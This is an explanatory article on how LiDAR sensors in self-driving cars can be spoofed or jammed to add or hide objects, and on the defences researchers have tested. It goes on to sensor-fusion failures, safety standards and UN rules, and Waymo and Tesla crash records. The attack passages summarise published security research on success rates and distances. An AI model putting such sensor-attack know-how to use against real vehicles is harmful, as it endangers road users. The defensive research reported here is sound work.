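With random timing, the sensor delays each pulse by a random amount and times the echo from the moment that pulse fired. Its own echo lands in the same part of the histogram each time, while pulses from other sources land in different places. In Grollius's test, this made the interfering peak 4.1 times smaller and left the real echo's peak almost unchanged.

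The earlier histogram has about 50 daylight detections in each bin and a threshold of 85. A foreign signal that adds 80 detections to one bin would create a false object. Random timing would reduce those 80 to about 20, for a total of 70, which is below the threshold, so the false object would disappear. If the signal added 200 detections, random timing would still leave about 49, for a total of 99, and the false object would remain.

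A pulse signature is a pattern that lets a sensor recognise its own echoes. Typically, the sensor sends two pulses separated by a randomly chosen gap and accepts only pairs of echoes with the same gap. Another car's LiDAR is unlikely to match that gap. But if someone floods the sensor with laser pulses, some pairs will have the right gap by chance.

### False objects and missing ones

In 2017 researchers could add about ten false points to a point cloud. In 2023 Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues added more than 6,000, enough to draw a recognisable car or person (*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*). They tested nine LiDAR models, whereas earlier studies each tested only one, usually Velodyne's spinning VLP-16.

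The VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which the researchers could feasibly place false points in a chosen shape. Random timing and pulse signatures stopped this on newer models, because an attacker must predict when the sensor will fire to control where each false point appears.

Hiding a real object takes less precision than faking one, because the false points don't have to form any shape. The foreign light only has to drown out the real echoes. Sato and colleagues found that this worked on newer sensors too, and could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 m square, enough to hide five cars.

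In a follow-up study, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid an object from a LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from up to 110 m away. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, and it could work even against sensors with pulse signatures.

At that speed, 20 m is roughly the braking distance on dry asphalt and leaves no time to react. If a car relied only on its LiDAR, first detected a pedestrian at 20 m and took half a second to start braking, it would reach the person at about 39 km/h.

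The tests took place on a closed private road, and a human drove the car at the higher speeds. The researchers also attacked a vehicle that was driving itself, but at no more than 15 km/h and with an older spinning LiDAR. Aiming is also difficult, because a sensor window 10 cm wide covers only about 0.05° from 110 m away, and a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m every tenth of a second.

These experiments show what skilled researchers can do with preparation, but not whether anyone has tried such an attack in traffic. If an attack caused a crash, the cause could be hard to identify afterwards, because LiDARs typically discard the raw signal and keep only the point cloud.

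### Shifting the car's position

False points can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its own location. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even in cities, where researchers had thought it was difficult because buildings and other fixed shapes give the software plenty to match. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that an error of 0.29 m on an ordinary road, or 0.74 m on a motorway, may be enough to take a car out of its lane.

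Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate of the car's movement with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't depend on outside light. It detected the false position with over 90% accuracy. The car then navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends. This works only temporarily, because small inertial errors add up. It also doesn't reveal obstacles that the attack has hidden.

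### A chip that checks timing and strength

In October 2026, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues presented a chip designed to reject pulses from other sources before they reach the point cloud (*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*). The chip varies both the gap between two pulses and their relative strength.

Suppose the first pulse is stronger than the second in a ratio of 5 to 3. Both hit the same object and lose the same share of their light, so their echoes keep that ratio whatever the object's brightness or distance. Foreign pulses that happen to match the gap between the two pulses will usually have the wrong ratio. However, a very bright road sign could saturate the detector, distort the ratio and make the chip reject a genuine echo.

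The team tested the idea with a pedestrian 40 m away. Under attack, an unprotected sensor lost every measurement, and the pedestrian disappeared from its data. A sensor with the two checks kept 73% of the measurements, and the pedestrian reappeared.

However, the chip did not perform the checks itself during this test. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards. They worked indoors and tested only one kind of attack. Nonaka and colleagues note that stopping an attacker who sends the sensor's own pulses back to it would require a different defence.

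The effect of the missing 27% on pedestrian detection depends on where the gaps fall. A LiDAR with 0.05° resolution would normally place about 250 points on a small child 40 m away. If the losses were scattered evenly, about 180 points would remain, plenty to show that someone was there. But if the losses were concentrated in one part of the view, the LiDAR could miss the child entirely.

The difference is greater for an object that returns only three points. If each point has an independent 27% chance of being lost, all three disappear in about 2% of scans. If they are always lost together, the object disappears in 27% of scans. Random gaps would also tend to fill in on the next scan. The published success rate doesn't show whether points are lost independently or together, or whether the gaps stay in the same place between scans.

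The prototype's range is also limited. It reached 120 m for a target that reflects 90% of the light, but only 50 m for one that reflects 10%. A car can stop within 50 m from about 65 km/h on wet asphalt, so the sensor might suit city streets but not motorways. Nonaka and colleagues attribute the limited range to an inefficient optical part in the test set-up, so a better version may reach further.

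### Recovering a jammed point cloud

In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues described a different approach, which uses a neural network to filter out an attacker's light. Many modern LiDARs measure several directions at once. The attacker's light reaches all the active detectors in the same pattern, whereas real echoes differ because the objects are at different distances. The researchers trained the network to find the shared pattern in the raw signal and remove it.

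They tested it on a LiDAR that measures 96 directions at once, which they had developed with a major supplier. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The secure chip's figure was also 73%, but that was a percentage of points, not whole vehicles.

The vehicles in the test were about 3 to 59 m away. The test did not measure how well the network recovers pedestrians, who return fewer points than vehicles do. On a high-end desktop graphics card, the network processed about 32 scans per second, which is fast enough for driving. A carmaker would need to install comparable computing power in the car or run the network only when a simpler program detects an attack.

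### Comparing sensors, and FMCW

A car can also compare its LiDAR data with data from its cameras and radar. If the LiDAR shows a wall across the road but the other sensors show a clear road, the wall may be false. If the camera shows a pedestrian where the LiDAR shows only noise, the car can still brake.

Checking the LiDAR against a camera works less well in the dark, when the camera may also miss a pedestrian the LiDAR has missed. Cameras are also poor at judging distance, so a false object in line with a real one can be consistent with the image. Nonaka and colleagues cite successful attacks on systems that combine several sensors. Even when a comparison reveals a conflict, the car still has to determine which sensor is wrong.

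FMCW LiDAR has some built-in protection because most light from other sources does not produce the steady frequency difference that the sensor measures. However, Nonaka and colleagues consider FMCW LiDAR still too complex and expensive for most cars.

### Are newer sensors harder to deceive?

The newer sensors are much better protected against attacks that add false objects, but not against attacks that hide real ones. Hiding an object is probably more dangerous, since a false wall makes a car brake unnecessarily, while a car that misses a pedestrian may not brake at all.

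The improvement comes from the electronics, not from removing the spinning parts. Nonaka and colleagues cite Hesai's Pandar128, a spinning unit, as an example of a LiDAR with random gaps between pulses.

Chips may help more in future because they make it cheaper to measure many directions at once. In simulated attacks based on nuScenes, the network built by Yoshida and colleagues recovered 68% of points when the LiDAR measured one direction at a time and 86% when it measured five. Measuring more than five at once added almost nothing, so today's chip-based sensors may already collect enough data for this defence, but manufacturers would have to give the software access to the raw signal.

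## What happens to the car when its LiDAR fails?

When a car's LiDAR fails, its cameras and radar still work, and the car should be able to use them to stop safely. But much of the published software that combines cameras with LiDAR detects almost nothing once the LiDAR data disappears, even when the camera images are perfect.

### Removing the LiDAR data

A fused detector uses camera and LiDAR data together to detect objects. BEVFusion, one of the best known, turns the camera images and the LiDAR point cloud into two overhead maps, combines them and detects objects in the combined map. To simulate a sensor failure, researchers train the detector on complete data, then test it with an empty point cloud or no camera images.

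Three teams did this with BEVFusion on the nuScenes dataset: *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) and *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The table gives mAP, the usual detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lower four rows are detectors designed to tolerate failures. The last row comes from *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026), and its single-sensor scores are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

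| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (three tests) | 66.9 to 68.5 | 0.0 to 1.1 | 56.2 to 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

BEVFusion keeps about 85% of its score without cameras but almost none without LiDAR. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) had already found that the fused detectors of the time detected no objects without LiDAR points.

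A partial LiDAR failure does less damage than a total one. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, randomly removing a large share of the LiDAR points lowered BEVFusion's score from 68.5 to 50.1. Simulated dirt on the cameras lowered it only to 65.7.

Losing part of the LiDAR's view is worse than losing scattered points. When Zhang and colleagues cut the view from 360° to the 120° in front of the car, BEVFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 20.2. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a detector that worked normally inside the 120° and found nothing outside it would score about 22. BEVFusion therefore seems to have hardly used the cameras where it had no LiDAR points.

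In all these tests, the software received no alert that a sensor had failed. A real car could detect that the data had stopped and switch to a separate camera-only detector, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the car has to drive without recognizing objects.

### Why the software relies on LiDAR

A simplified example shows why training on complete data produces this weakness. Suppose the software estimates the distance to a car 50 m away by averaging two readings, one from a LiDAR with a typical error of 2 cm and one from stereo cameras with a typical error of 64 cm. The most accurate average weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error, so the weight of the camera reading is

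0.02² / (0.02² + 0.64²) ≈ 0.001

This weighting is the best choice as long as both sensors work. If the LiDAR reading drops to zero and the weights stay the same, the software estimates the distance to the car as 5 cm instead of 50 m.

The way neural networks learn can make the imbalance worse. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that a network trained on several inputs comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest. LiDAR measures distance directly, while the camera part of the network has to learn to estimate it. Once the LiDAR part has removed most of the errors, few are left to train the camera part.

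Some detectors also need LiDAR to interpret the camera images. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that could place camera information on an overhead map either with or without LiDAR distances. When they removed the LiDAR data, the detector scored 0.0 if forced to use the method that relies on LiDAR distances and 31.6 on the same images if forced to use the other method.

### Training for a missing sensor

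The usual remedy is sensor dropout, which hides one sensor's data from the network in some training examples. Zhang and colleagues varied how often they hid the LiDAR data. Their detector scored 5.2 without LiDAR when they never hid it in training, 22.1 when they hid it in 10% of examples, and 32.8 when they hid it in 25%. When they hid it in 50% and never hid the camera data, the detector did no better without LiDAR than at 25%, and much worse without cameras.

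Dropout alone is not enough. BEVFusion trained with it scored only 12.1 without LiDAR, and its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues' add-on, Grace-BEV, first trains the camera part by itself, then learns to combine it with LiDAR. It avoids the loss of accuracy and adds just 0.05 milliseconds of processing per scan on a data-centre graphics card.

MoME, a detector built by Park and colleagues, sends each possible object to a camera decoder, a LiDAR decoder or a decoder that uses both. When the LiDAR data disappears, 92% of the possible objects go to the camera decoder. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a similar design that also accounts for the weather and the time of day.

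Even good failure-tolerant software is limited by the sensors that still work. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so Grace-BEV's 32.8 is about what a car without LiDAR would achieve. MambaFusion does better, perhaps partly because it combines eight successive frames. These mAP scores may understate how safely the car could stop, as they can for any camera-only detector.

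In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested complete driving systems in a simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic offence. TransFuser, an established system, scored 36.4 with faulty LiDAR data and 32.1 with faulty camera images. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the test doesn't show which sensor mattered more, but it suggests that driving depends less on LiDAR than 3D detection does. A car also has to obey traffic lights, and a LiDAR-only version often ran red ones.

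Tao and colleagues raised the score with faulty LiDAR data to 44.9 by estimating how reliable each part of each sensor's view was. But for a sensor that stops working completely, they recommend a separate signal of its health or a fallback policy.

### From a fault to a safe stop

UN Regulation No. 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, sets out what a car has to do:

1. **Test itself.** The system checks continuously for faults and confirms that it still performs as it should. One suggested check is that, since the car started, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range.
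2. **Respond to reduced range.** If weather shortens the detection range, the system can slow down, refuse to switch on or return control to the driver.
3. **Ask the driver to take over.** The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond.
4. **Stop.** If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a halt, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it can start braking at once.

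At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 m in 10 seconds and another 139 m while braking at 4 m/s². After a LiDAR failure, it might have to drive more than 450 m using its other sensors. A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, so it has to start slowing down or stopping immediately.

A car can often handle a partial fault by slowing down. In the earlier example, a film on the window cut a LiDAR's range from 250 m to 150 m. With a half-second reaction time on wet asphalt, the car's highest safe speed would fall from 152 km/h to 117 km/h.

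The car can only respond to a fault it detects. A dead LiDAR is easy to detect because it stops sending data, but a blocked one still sends some. Software can check for missing echoes from the road just ahead, or compare the point cloud with a stored map. Tao and colleagues' reliability estimates could also help. Their measure of uncertainty rose 38-fold when something blocked a wedge of the LiDAR's view, but only about threefold when scattered false points appeared. The weight that Grace-BEV gives to its LiDAR-guided method would not make a good alarm, because it fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 when all the LiDAR data disappeared.

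A LiDAR can also work normally but point in the wrong direction. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which the alignment between cameras and LiDAR drifted by 0.5° to 2° in use. An error of 0.5° makes an object 50 m away appear 44 cm to the side of its true position.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives unusually explicit fallback rules for a self-driving racing car. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed signal, or both satellite and LiDAR positioning. If it loses only LiDAR positioning, it continues as normal. That last rule would be unsafe for a road car that also used LiDAR to find obstacles, because satellite positioning can't detect pedestrians.

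Developers of driverless taxis are less specific. Waymo says its cars have cameras, radar and LiDAR with overlapping views all around the vehicle, so that one kind of sensor can back up another. According to its 2021 safety report, the cars check their systems for faults thousands of times per second, and a backup computer can stop the car if the main one fails. Depending on the road, the traffic and how serious the fault is, the car may pull over or stop where it is.

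Waymo says its sensor-cleaning system keeps cars from having to pull over, but the company doesn't state how far or how fast a car may drive with a failed LiDAR. Where the car stops matters because a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, while one that pulls over has to check the lanes beside and behind it with its remaining sensors.

### When one cause disables both sensors

Backup sensors help most when they fail independently. Suppose two sensors cover the same area and each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

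Now suppose that 2% of failures have a cause that disables both sensors. With λ for the failure rate and β for the shared fraction, the joint rate per hour is approximately

βλ + (1 − β)²λ²

If 2% of failures are shared, the probability that both sensors fail in the same hour is about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, because the independent part is too small to matter. This is 2,000 times the probability if all failures were independent. In a fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drive 16 hours a day, a taxi would lose both sensors in the same hour about 12 times a year, rather than about once in 170 years.

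Stopping quickly after one sensor fails makes it less likely that another will fail independently before the car stops. It doesn't help if a single cause disables both sensors at once, and adding a third sensor doesn't help if the same cause disables that too. The 2% is only an illustration, because a real figure would require failure data that the makers haven't published.

| Shared cause | What can happen | What helps |
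|---|---|---|
| Identical chips | A design or manufacturing defect affects every unit | A different model, or another kind of sensor |
| Shared firmware | One faulty update stops all the LiDARs, possibly across a fleet | Updating a few cars at a time, and separate software for the backup |
| Shared power | One blown fuse or dead battery disables both sensors | Separate supplies and wiring |
| Shared weather | Snow or fog blinds cameras and LiDAR together | Radar, lower speeds or not driving |

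The formula fits weather least well, because a snowstorm is not a rare random fault and may last for hours. Switching to the camera also helps little if the weather obscures its view too. Zhang and colleagues found that in the most severe simulated snow, BEVFusion scored 0.5 and Grace-BEV raised this only to 2.5. Park and colleagues found that MoME hardly changed its behaviour in fog or snow, sending at least 95% of candidates to the decoder that uses both sensors.

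Fusion software can itself be the shared cause of failure. If a car's only detector were one like BEVFusion, every complete LiDAR failure would also make its cameras useless for 3D detection. The car would lose both at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 50 times the rate in the 2% example, no matter how well its engineers had separated the hardware.

### What the standards ask

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen and how easily a person could control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car tends to need a high level because nobody on board can take control.

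At level D, the standard's target for random hardware failures that would create the hazard is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. If losing both sensors were enough to create the hazard, the example's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would be 20 times too high, and the shared fraction would have to fall below 0.1% to meet the target. The target doesn't count firmware errors because they aren't random. The standard covers them through requirements for design, review and testing, and it also requires engineers to look for causes that could make several parts fail at once.

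ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, it covers a LiDAR missing a chain that hangs between two scan lines, which may not count as a fault under ISO 26262. Engineers have to identify conditions that could cause such errors, test the system in them and search for dangerous situations they hadn't thought of. The standard leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk, since no test can cover every possible scene.

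ISO's draft test method and DIN SAE SPEC 91471, a German-American specification, help buyers compare LiDAR sensors measured under the same conditions. This would make a range of "250 m" easier to interpret, but a good test result would not show that the car can operate safely if that sensor fails.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The UN adopted its first global regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). An AI-generated summary of the article gives January 2027 as the start date. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses "no unreasonable risk".

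They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft used this approach instead of a single pass mark for performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must include simulations, track tests and driving on real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars once they are in use.

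The UN adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The global technical regulation is for countries including the US and China. Those that vote for it must begin their own rule-making, but they don't have to adopt the text unchanged. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, such as EU members and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records changes to its fallback requirements as late as June.

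| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Is LiDAR compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| UN | No. 157 applies to motorway lane-keeping; the broader rules are adopted but not yet in force | No |
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated cars to detect malfunctions and reach a safe state | No |
| China | Mandatory standard drafted and awaiting approval in June 2026 | Not in published summaries |
| US | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; no federal performance standard for automated driving | No |

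According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's standard will add detail to the UN rules for two kinds of car: those that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, and those that need no human within stated conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) describes minimum safety requirements for each level of automation and standardised test scenarios, but mentions no compulsory sensor.

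In the US, NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did after Waymo's collisions with chains and gates. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes a test of whether a car brakes for pedestrians in the dark, but lets the manufacturer choose the sensor.

Performance rules can still favour LiDAR indirectly. A manufacturer may find it easiest to prove the 130 m detection range in UN Regulation No. 157 with a sensor that measures distance directly. A manufacturer that relies on cameras and radar can also get approval if it meets the same requirement. Both have to show the authority what the car does when a sensor fails, but the public rarely sees the full safety case.

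## Is a car with LiDAR safer than one that relies on cameras?

Waymo's driverless cars, which carry LiDAR, radar and cameras, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Tesla's driverless cars use only cameras, and Tesla has published data on too few miles for a useful comparison. Even if Tesla catches up in mileage, the crash rates won't show how much difference the LiDAR makes, because the two companies also run different software in different places.

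### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called LiDAR "a fool's errand" in 2019 and dismissed it as "expensive and unnecessary", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*. A serious argument for relying on cameras is that people drive with their eyes, and road signs, lane markings and brake lights are designed to be seen. A camera image should therefore contain nearly everything a driver needs, and the remaining task is to interpret it. Any self-driving car has to interpret images well anyway, since an ordinary LiDAR can't tell a red light from a green one.

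A cheap sensor can also go on every car a company sells, and those cars can record rare events for the software to learn from. About 3.2 million Teslas in the US have used Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most advanced driver-assistance system, according to Electrek (2026). If each drove only 1,000 miles (1,600 km) a year with FSD on, they would cover 3.2 billion miles in a year. That is about twelve times the distance in Waymo's latest safety analysis, which covers its driverless driving up to June 2026.

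Musk also objects that sensors can give conflicting readings. In an August 2025 post on X, he argued that LiDAR and radar make a car less safe because the software can't determine which sensor is right, and he said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on motorways. Waymo's cars have since started driving on a growing network of motorways. Castillo (2026) argues more mildly in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* that every extra sensor gives the software one more input to reconcile, while camera-based driving keeps improving.

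Castillo, who owns two cars from the American manufacturer Rivian, also points out that a company can benefit from LiDAR without fitting it to every car. Rivian plans to use data from its LiDAR-equipped cars to train the software in cars without it.

### The case for a second measurement

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued the opposite in August 2026, in a talk at Startup School, which is run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He accepted that cameras are reasonable for driver assistance, or for a car that only has to drive about as well as a person. But he said that for a car that has to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing leads to a "safety curve that flattens out way too early".

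Some rough numbers illustrate his point. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.23 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. Suppose blinded cameras caused one such crash every 20 million miles, or 0.05 per million. A camera-only car that was perfect in every other way would still have less than a quarter of the human rate, but it could never match Waymo's rate of about 0.014.

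The 0.05 figure is invented, and the dispute depends on the real one. If blinded cameras cause one serious crash every billion miles, the limit they put on a camera-only car's safety is too high to matter.

Dolgov gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix in which the LiDAR could identify a pedestrian but the cameras picked up almost nothing. A camera-only car could slow down or stop in such a storm, as a sensible driver would, provided it detected how poor its camera images were.

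Waymo also values LiDAR in good weather. Its short-range units cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can assign an exact distance to objects in the camera image. The company considers this critical near opening car doors and pedestrians, where a few centimetres can matter.

### When the sensors disagree

Musk's objection about conflicting sensors describes a real trade-off. Suppose that a camera and a LiDAR each miss one hazard in 1,000 and each raise one false alarm per 100,000 km, and that their errors are independent. The result then depends on when the software brakes:

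| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor detects a hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Brake only if both detect it | 2 in 1,000 | Almost none |

Adding a LiDAR can therefore make a car worse at detecting hazards, but only if the software requires both sensors to detect a hazard before braking. Braking when either sensor detects one nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms. Real software does better than these simple rules by giving each sensor more weight in the conditions where it works better. Dolgov says Waymo processes the data from each kind of sensor separately before combining them, so an object detected by only one kind should still reach the later stages.

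Adding LiDAR to cameras helps less if both sensors tend to miss the same things. For example, a thin, dark chain at night is hard for both to detect.

### What is left of the cost argument

LiDAR was expensive in 2019, but a forward-facing unit now costs about 1,000 yuan. According to 雷峰网, the dispute in China is about family cars that sell for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, so the sensor would add 0.5% to 1% to the price.

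The cost is even smaller for a driverless taxi. Six LiDARs at $200 each, spread over a working life of 300,000 miles, cost 0.4 cents per mile.

A carmaker that adds LiDAR has to pay for labelled training data, more computing, alignment and cleaning, as well as the sensor itself. Tesla would also have the problem of millions of cars already on the road without it. Rivian faces a small version of this problem. Castillo reports that the company will not upgrade the R2 SUVs it has already sold without LiDAR.

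### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety data of any driverless service. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table uses Waymo's figures for 220.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to March 2026. The counts were calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo gives.

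| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | −82% |

A September update extended the analysis to 270 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, almost the same reductions as before.

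Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck can't explain the gap. The count would vary if Waymo repeated the same 220.6 million miles many times, and a standard 95% confidence interval puts the long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes. That is 83% to 99% below the human figure, if the human figure is treated as exact.

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and annual mileage from the counties where its cars drive. They leave out motorways, then give more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. They also assume that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would fall to about 73%, which is still large.

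The choice of city matters more. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar across cities, between 0.57 and 0.93 per million miles, but the human rate ranges from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 62% lower in Los Angeles. A company could look much safer than its rival simply because it started in a different city.

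Insurance claims show a similar result. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. So the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

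These results don't isolate the effect of LiDAR, and the crash types suggest that other factors contribute a lot. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected at human rates. They had 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with 60 expected. People often cause these crashes by speeding, drinking or looking at their phones. A camera-only self-driving car can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, so it should avoid many of them too.

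There were 6 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 81. LiDAR may well have contributed to the difference, especially at night. The published figures don't separate day from night, though doing so would make the comparison between LiDAR and cameras more informative.

Waymo's figures also leave out two of the hardest conditions for sensors. The benchmark excludes motorways, where a car needs to detect obstacles from furthest away, and the cities it covers get no significant snow. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

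*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reported driverless crashes to the US government from 2021 to 2024. It compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in crashes at intersections. The method doesn't use mileage, so it can include every company but can't show which one crashes least often.

### Tesla's driverless miles

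In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the time, Waymo had published data on almost 600 times as many miles.

With no injury crashes in only 380,000 miles, Tesla's robotaxis could be as safe as Waymo's or no safer than an ordinary driver. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.35 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have an average of 1.3 in 380,000 miles, and none about 28% of the time. A car as safe as Waymo's would have none about 77% of the time.

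Tesla would need to drive about 900,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower injury-crash rate than the human average in Austin. For serious-injury crashes, it would need about 18 million miles without one. "Notable" is also Tesla's own term, and the company may not apply it to every crash in which someone reports an injury.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in a few of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to the US road-safety regulator's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026). Eight crashes followed in about two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two that injured people happened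 at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board.

Neither article gives the cars' mileage, so it is unclear whether eight crashes is many or few. Minor bumps are common in driverless fleets' crash reports because US rules require operators to report any contact that causes damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph (1.6 km/h).

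Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been increasing faster than its mileage. The newsletter is strongly critical of Tesla. With so few crashes, a few more in one month can change the rate a lot.

### Tesla's driver-assistance crashes

Far more Teslas use driver assistance than drive without anyone at the wheel. The crash record of the assisted cars is even harder to interpret, because it reflects both the car and the driver. The driver can hide a sensor's weakness by braking in time, or let a small error become a serious crash by not paying attention.

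Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths and complain that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 in the same period of 2025.

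Miles driven with these systems have also risen, so the counts don't show that the systems have become more dangerous. Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead considers Tesla's method too lax and says that crashes have risen faster than miles here too.

The crash data may also be incomplete. Tesla gets much of it automatically over the mobile network. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a car sends no data after a crash severe enough to destroy its communication equipment. If so, the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing from the data.

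Many failures of driver assistance have nothing to do with measuring distance. NHTSA is separately investigating cars that broke traffic laws while using FSD, for example by driving through red lights, and notes that the violations seem most frequent at intersections. An ordinary LiDAR cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

### Glare, fog and dust

Another US investigation is more relevant to the camera-only design. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining four crashes in which cars were using FSD in poor visibility, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. It is considering whether six more are related, according to Just Auto.

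NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in which glare or something in the air, such as dust, impaired the cameras, and FSD either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor. It began updating this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced that its cameras could overcome glare by counting photons directly, but in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had this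 feature.

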